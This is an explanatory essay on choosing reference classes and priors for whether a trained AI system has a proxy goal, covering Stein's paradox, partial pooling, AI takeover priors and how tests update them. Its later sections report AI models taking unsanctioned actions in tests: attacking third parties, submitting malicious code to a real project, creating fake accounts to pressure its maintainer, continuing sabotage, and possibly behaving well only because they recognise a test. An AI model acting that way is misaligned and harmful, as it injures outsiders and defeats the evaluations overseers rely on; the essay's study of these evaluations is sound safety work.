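A famous result in statistics seems to make m less important, because it shows that pooling can help even when the quantities are unrelated. *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Efron and Morris, 1977) presented it to a general audience in Scientific American. Early in the 1970 baseball season, Carl Morris recorded the batting averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times. The obvious way to predict a player's average for the rest of the season is to use the average so far. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) recounts that moving every player's figure most of the way towards the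 group average of 0.265 cut the total squared error by more than two thirds.

The method is a form of partial pooling in which the data determine the weight. It moved Roberto Clemente's average from 0.400 to 0.294, about a fifth as far from the group average as before. With 45 attempts per player, this implies an m of roughly 165. Charles Stein and Willard James had proved that this kind of estimate has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. The version that pulls towards the group average requires at least four quantities.

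The proof doesn't require the quantities to be related. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss an example in which Efron and Morris add the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of a sample of cars are foreign, pulling that figure towards the new average of about 27% still lowers the expected total error, even though nobody thinks Clemente's batting is evidence about cars.

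The method reduces the *total* error over all the quantities, but any one estimate can get worse, so it does not justify pooling foxes, mazes and language models without asking whether they are relevant to each other. A player named Rodriguez had an early average of 0.222, which the method moved to 0.256, and he hit 0.226 for the rest of the season. Efron worries most about a case that really is unusual, which he calls the "Clemente problem". If the 18 figures were cure rates for experimental drugs, pulling the best drug down from 0.400 to 0.294 would be less appealing. The developer wants a good estimate for one language-model agent, and a more accurate figure for evolution does not make up for a worse one for the agent. The proof also assumes measurements with normally distributed errors of equal variance, which a class with a single case does not provide.

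Vassend and colleagues point out that the estimate can depend on which outcome is recorded. A sample with 40% foreign cars has 60% domestic cars, and someone could enter either number. Both move towards the average of about 27%, so the estimates are below 40% foreign and below 60% domestic. They cannot both be right, because they add up to less than 100%. The same problem affects estimates from the 25 AI cases. Suppose the developer records the eight language models that did *not* exploit their tests, while still recording failures for the other classes. The overall share becomes 19/25, and at m = 10 the estimate is that 78% of language models avoid the proxy. That leaves 22% with a proxy outcome, compared with 36% when failures are recorded for every class.

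Including evolution comes close to mixing failures with successes, because humans failed by the standard of what selection scored, while the other cases failed by what their designers wanted. Pooling can help with a particular class only after someone has judged that the numbers measure the same thing and that the classes are similar enough for data from one to inform the estimate for another.

### Why four classes barely determine m

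The 18 batting averages gave a usable estimate of how much players differ. The four AI classes do not. To see this, assume that their true rates come from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with an average of 0.52 and a spread set by m. We can then calculate how probable the four counts on the list would be for different values of m:

- m = 1: 0.00067
- m = 3: 0.00092
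- m = 10: 0.00067
- m = 100: 0.00034
- identical classes: 0.00029

The counts fit best with m at about 3, which gives an estimate of 0.27 for language models. But the counts would still be about a third as probable if the four classes were identical, and m = 1 and m = 10 fit equally well. Someone who initially thought m = 100 was twice as plausible as m = 10 would consider them about equally plausible after seeing the counts. For language models, m = 100 gives an estimate of 0.49 and m = 10 gives 0.36.

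This problem arises generally when there are few groups. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* reports simulations in which the variation between only five groups was hard to estimate, and one common method did badly. Efron notes that methods that learn the spread from the data need many parallel problems to work well. With few groups, *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends using outside information. For example, if earlier research suggests that groups typically differ by about 10 points, but anything from 5 to 20 is plausible, the analyst should build that range into the model and check whether other reasonable assumptions change the conclusion.

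No earlier research of this kind exists for AI, so the outside information is mostly a judgement about how similar the training processes are. Someone who believes that several goals usually fit the training data, and that training usually produces a simple one, has a reason to choose a large m, while a small m suits the view that selection on a genome tells us almost nothing about gradient descent. Partial pooling turns the disagreements about which cases to include into a disagreement about the value of m, which makes it easier to see how much they matter. However, Kass (2010) argues in *Comment* that indirect evidence is sometimes better used informally.

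Using a single m also assumes that language models resemble human evolution as much as they resemble game agents, which few people on either side believe. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (2021) describes ten quantities that form two clusters, where pulling each quantity towards its cluster's average works better than pulling all ten towards a single average. The developer could pool language models with game agents and leave evolution out, or give each class its own weight. But each extra weight is another number to estimate, and four classes are too few to do that.

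Adding more classes would help more than adding cases to the existing four. In the simulations in *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019), larger groups improved the results, but having more groups improved them more. For trained AI systems, that would mean recording outcomes separately for many combinations of training method, type of reward and α, even if each combination had only a few independently trained systems.

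## How much the class matters once a system can be tested

If two plausible classes give priors as far apart as 0.90 and 0.23, some people conclude that the method is worthless. Others are less worried, because a developer can test the new system and use the results to correct a bad prior.

### Reference class tennis

The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an argument about how suddenly AI might transform the world. The economist Robin Hanson had compared self-improving AI to earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one after the invention of agriculture, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Another writer compared belief in such a change to religious prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly always failed. Yudkowsky answered that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life. Each class supported what its proposer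 already thought, and Yudkowsky suspects that people often search until they find a class that supports their view.

Yudkowsky accepts that past cases predict some things well. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had with earlier work. A student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier essays as those are to each other. Yudkowsky's rule is that when a new case differs from the past cases more than they differ among themselves, the comparison is only an analogy, and success at predicting homework is no reason to trust it.

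By this rule, game-playing agents are a poor class for a new language-model agent, since they resemble each other much more than they resemble it. Earlier language models are a better class, although a new model is often more capable than any of them. But the rule is not enough on its own, because the past cases also need to be similar to each other. A list that mixes maze agents with human evolution easily satisfies the rule, since its members have so little in common that almost any AI system would fit in.

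One reply to Yudkowsky is that the difference is a matter of degree, since even predicting this year's essays from last year's assumes that nothing important has changed. Another is that the forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments could also choose among many reference classes for each question, and the best of them did well, which is some evidence that people can choose sensibly. But those forecasters learned whether their predictions were right, and nobody has a comparable record for predictions about proxy goals.

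Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, objects to how people use the term "outside view". It originally meant predicting from a reference class and ignoring the details of the new case. Kokotajlo found people using it for many other things, including deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He listed things people call the outside view and things they call its opposite, the inside view, and one well-known model of AI progress was on both lists. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and worries that people trust the rest because reference classes have a good reputation. He likes reference classes and wants people to name the one they are using. Someone who says that "on the outside view" a new agent probably has a proxy goal may be relying on four game-playing agents or on a hunch, and a listener can challenge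 the choice of reference class only in the first case.

### What a spread of estimates can show

The most direct defence of using several classes is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which estimates the risk from AI far more capable than humans. Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep proposing rival classes indefinitely, but argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of the estimates shows what range is reasonable. The paper also shows which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

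The study uses six classes: the arrival of much more intelligent species, other proposed threats of human extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, AI systems so far, and defective products. Freitas-Groff collected several frequencies for each class and converted them to a common period, such as fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave less weight to measures that largely repeated each other, and gave the species and extinction-threat classes the most weight. The prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

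Much of that spread comes from choices within a class. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the rate is 50%. If all eight great ape species count, and the other seven caused no extinctions, the average is about 6%. If all 450 or so primate species count, it is 0.1%.

The method of averaging matters too. An ordinary weighted average over the classes gives a fifty-year risk of about 4%, while a geometric average of the odds gives about 0.03%. For example, suppose two classes suggest risks of 10% and 0.01%. Their ordinary average is about 5%, almost all of it from the higher figure. The geometric average is the square root of the product of the two odds, which gives a risk of about 0.3%.

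The defence is partly convincing. Reporting a wide range is more honest than reporting one figure from a favourite class, and Freitas-Groff recommends treating these priors as a starting point. But a range built from chosen classes is not a confidence interval, and the true rate may lie outside it.

The study also answers a different question from how often trained systems learn proxy goals, so its 1-in-6 figure can't serve as a prior for them. An assistant that keeps booking restaurants has a proxy goal but endangers nobody, and an AI could be very dangerous without a proxy goal if it does exactly what a malicious owner wants. A developer can also test a new agent by putting it in a separating situation and watching what it does, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction by trying it out.

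### What a test does to the two priors

Being able to test a system suggests an argument against spending much effort on choosing a reference class. Foxes, mazes and human evolution were useful when there were no capable AI systems to examine. Now that there are, tests of the system itself should outweigh any broad class.

Bayes' rule shows how far this is true. The odds of a proxy goal are its probability divided by the probability that there isn't one, so 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 and 0.23 to odds of about 0.3. After a test,

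new odds = old odds / L,

where L is how many times likelier the result is if the system has the intended goal than if it has a proxy goal. A result with L = 20 reduces odds of 9 to 0.45, which is a probability of 0.31.

| L | Starting from 0.90 | Starting from 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 0.022 | 0.0007 |

The gap between the two estimates shrinks from 67 percentage points before the test to about 30 points at L = 20 and 2 points at L = 400. The ratio between their odds is about 30 in every row, because the same evidence divides both odds by the same number. The ratio between their probabilities grows from about 4 before the test to about 21 at L = 20.

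Whether the remaining difference matters depends on how low the probability of a proxy goal must be before the developer will release the agent. If it only has to be below 50%, L = 20 is enough with either prior. If the limit is 1%, the developer needs an L of about 30 when starting from 0.23 and about 890 when starting from 0.90, so the choice of class still determines how much testing is enough.

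### How strong real tests are

For a pass to have L = 20, systems with proxy goals must pass no more than 5% of the time, even if systems with the intended goal always pass. Checking this requires running the test on systems known to have proxy goals, and choosing those systems is another reference class problem.

Researchers can train such systems on purpose, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their test for reward-seeking. The test was right about all three models. If we follow the convention of adding half a miss and half a success, the estimated miss rate is 0.5/4, or 12.5%, and L can be at most 8. Lowering the estimate to 5% would take nine correct results in a row. Even then, a proxy goal trained into a model deliberately may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

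A test can go wrong even when it puts the model in a good separating situation. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

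In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated challenges in which a model could get ahead by attacking third parties. They ran eight models on the challenges and read the models' reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
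| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5's is weak evidence that it learned the intended goal, because even a model that would do anything to finish the task wouldn't attack if it couldn't see how to.

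Opus 5.5 usually gave the right reason. But the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 were much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models attack less because they are better aligned or because they more often recognise the test.

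If some agents can recognise the test, L is limited however long the test is. Suppose an agent with a proxy goal attacks in 5% of scenarios. Its chance of getting through 100 independent scenarios without attacking is 0.6%, so a clean record would give an L of about 170. But if 30% of agents with proxy goals recognise the test throughout and behave well, at least 30% will pass, and L can't exceed 3.3 even with a million scenarios. At that limit, a clean record lowers the priors of 0.90 and 0.23 only to 0.73 and 0.08.

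The 30% is invented, and no published figure measures it. The closest is Anthropic's figure for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the model considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This is a share of one model's transcripts rather than a share of models, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does.

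Asking a model about its intentions seems to be even weaker evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident after adding up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. A model that would attack was therefore about as likely to give a good answer as one that wouldn't, which puts L close to 1.

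Results also vary with the design of the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants on safety research. When UK AISI separately tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The two studies tested different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the design, but a developer who ran only the first kind of test would not learn whether a model continues existing sabotage.

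A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. If an agent with the intended goal would attack in 1% of tests and an agent with a proxy goal in 50%, a single attack multiplies the odds of a proxy goal by 50. This raises the prior of 0.90 to 0.998 and the prior of 0.23 to 0.94, so the choice of class hardly matters. However, a model may attack because it believes nobody real is involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating such attacks as important evidence, partly because in the July incident Mythos 5 called its targets simulated although they were real.

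Direct tests are better evidence than any broad reference class about the behaviour they cover, and a developer who had to choose between them should choose the tests. But tests outweigh the class mainly when a system fails them. If a newer model passes but may have recognised the test, the developer still has to rely heavily on the prior from the reference class.

### Many predictions and one

Enough data can settle a dispute between two sets of predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025) consider two programs that predict which hospital patients will need to return. Both programs match the records for every group of patients that anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individuals by more than 5 percentage points. Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to define a new group, the patients to whom the first program gives the higher probability by more than 5 points. (If there are too few,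 they use the patients to whom it gives the lower probability by that margin.) The two average predictions for this group differ by more than 5 points, so the group's true rate must be more than 2.5 points away from at least one of them. The hospital corrects that program, which makes it more accurate overall, and repeats the process until the two rarely disagree. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this requires roughly 34,000 records for two fairly accurate programs.

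The same reasoning would work for the two priors, 0.90 and 0.23, if there were enough AI systems. If developers trained a thousand comparable agents and could establish what each one was pursuing, the share with proxy goals would have to differ from one or both priors by at least 33 points. For a single agent, having a proxy goal is about four times as probable under the higher prior, and not having one is nearly eight times as probable under the lower prior. Either result is some evidence about which prior was better, but it doesn't refute the other one, and the developer has to decide before seeing it.

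The method is more useful for predicting what one model will do across many tasks. A company that runs a model on millions of coding jobs could take two programs that predict which jobs the model will cheat on, check a sample by hand, and correct whichever program is wrong. When the company trains a successor, it again has one new system with no record, and it still has to decide which of the available probabilities to act on, a question Hájek left open.
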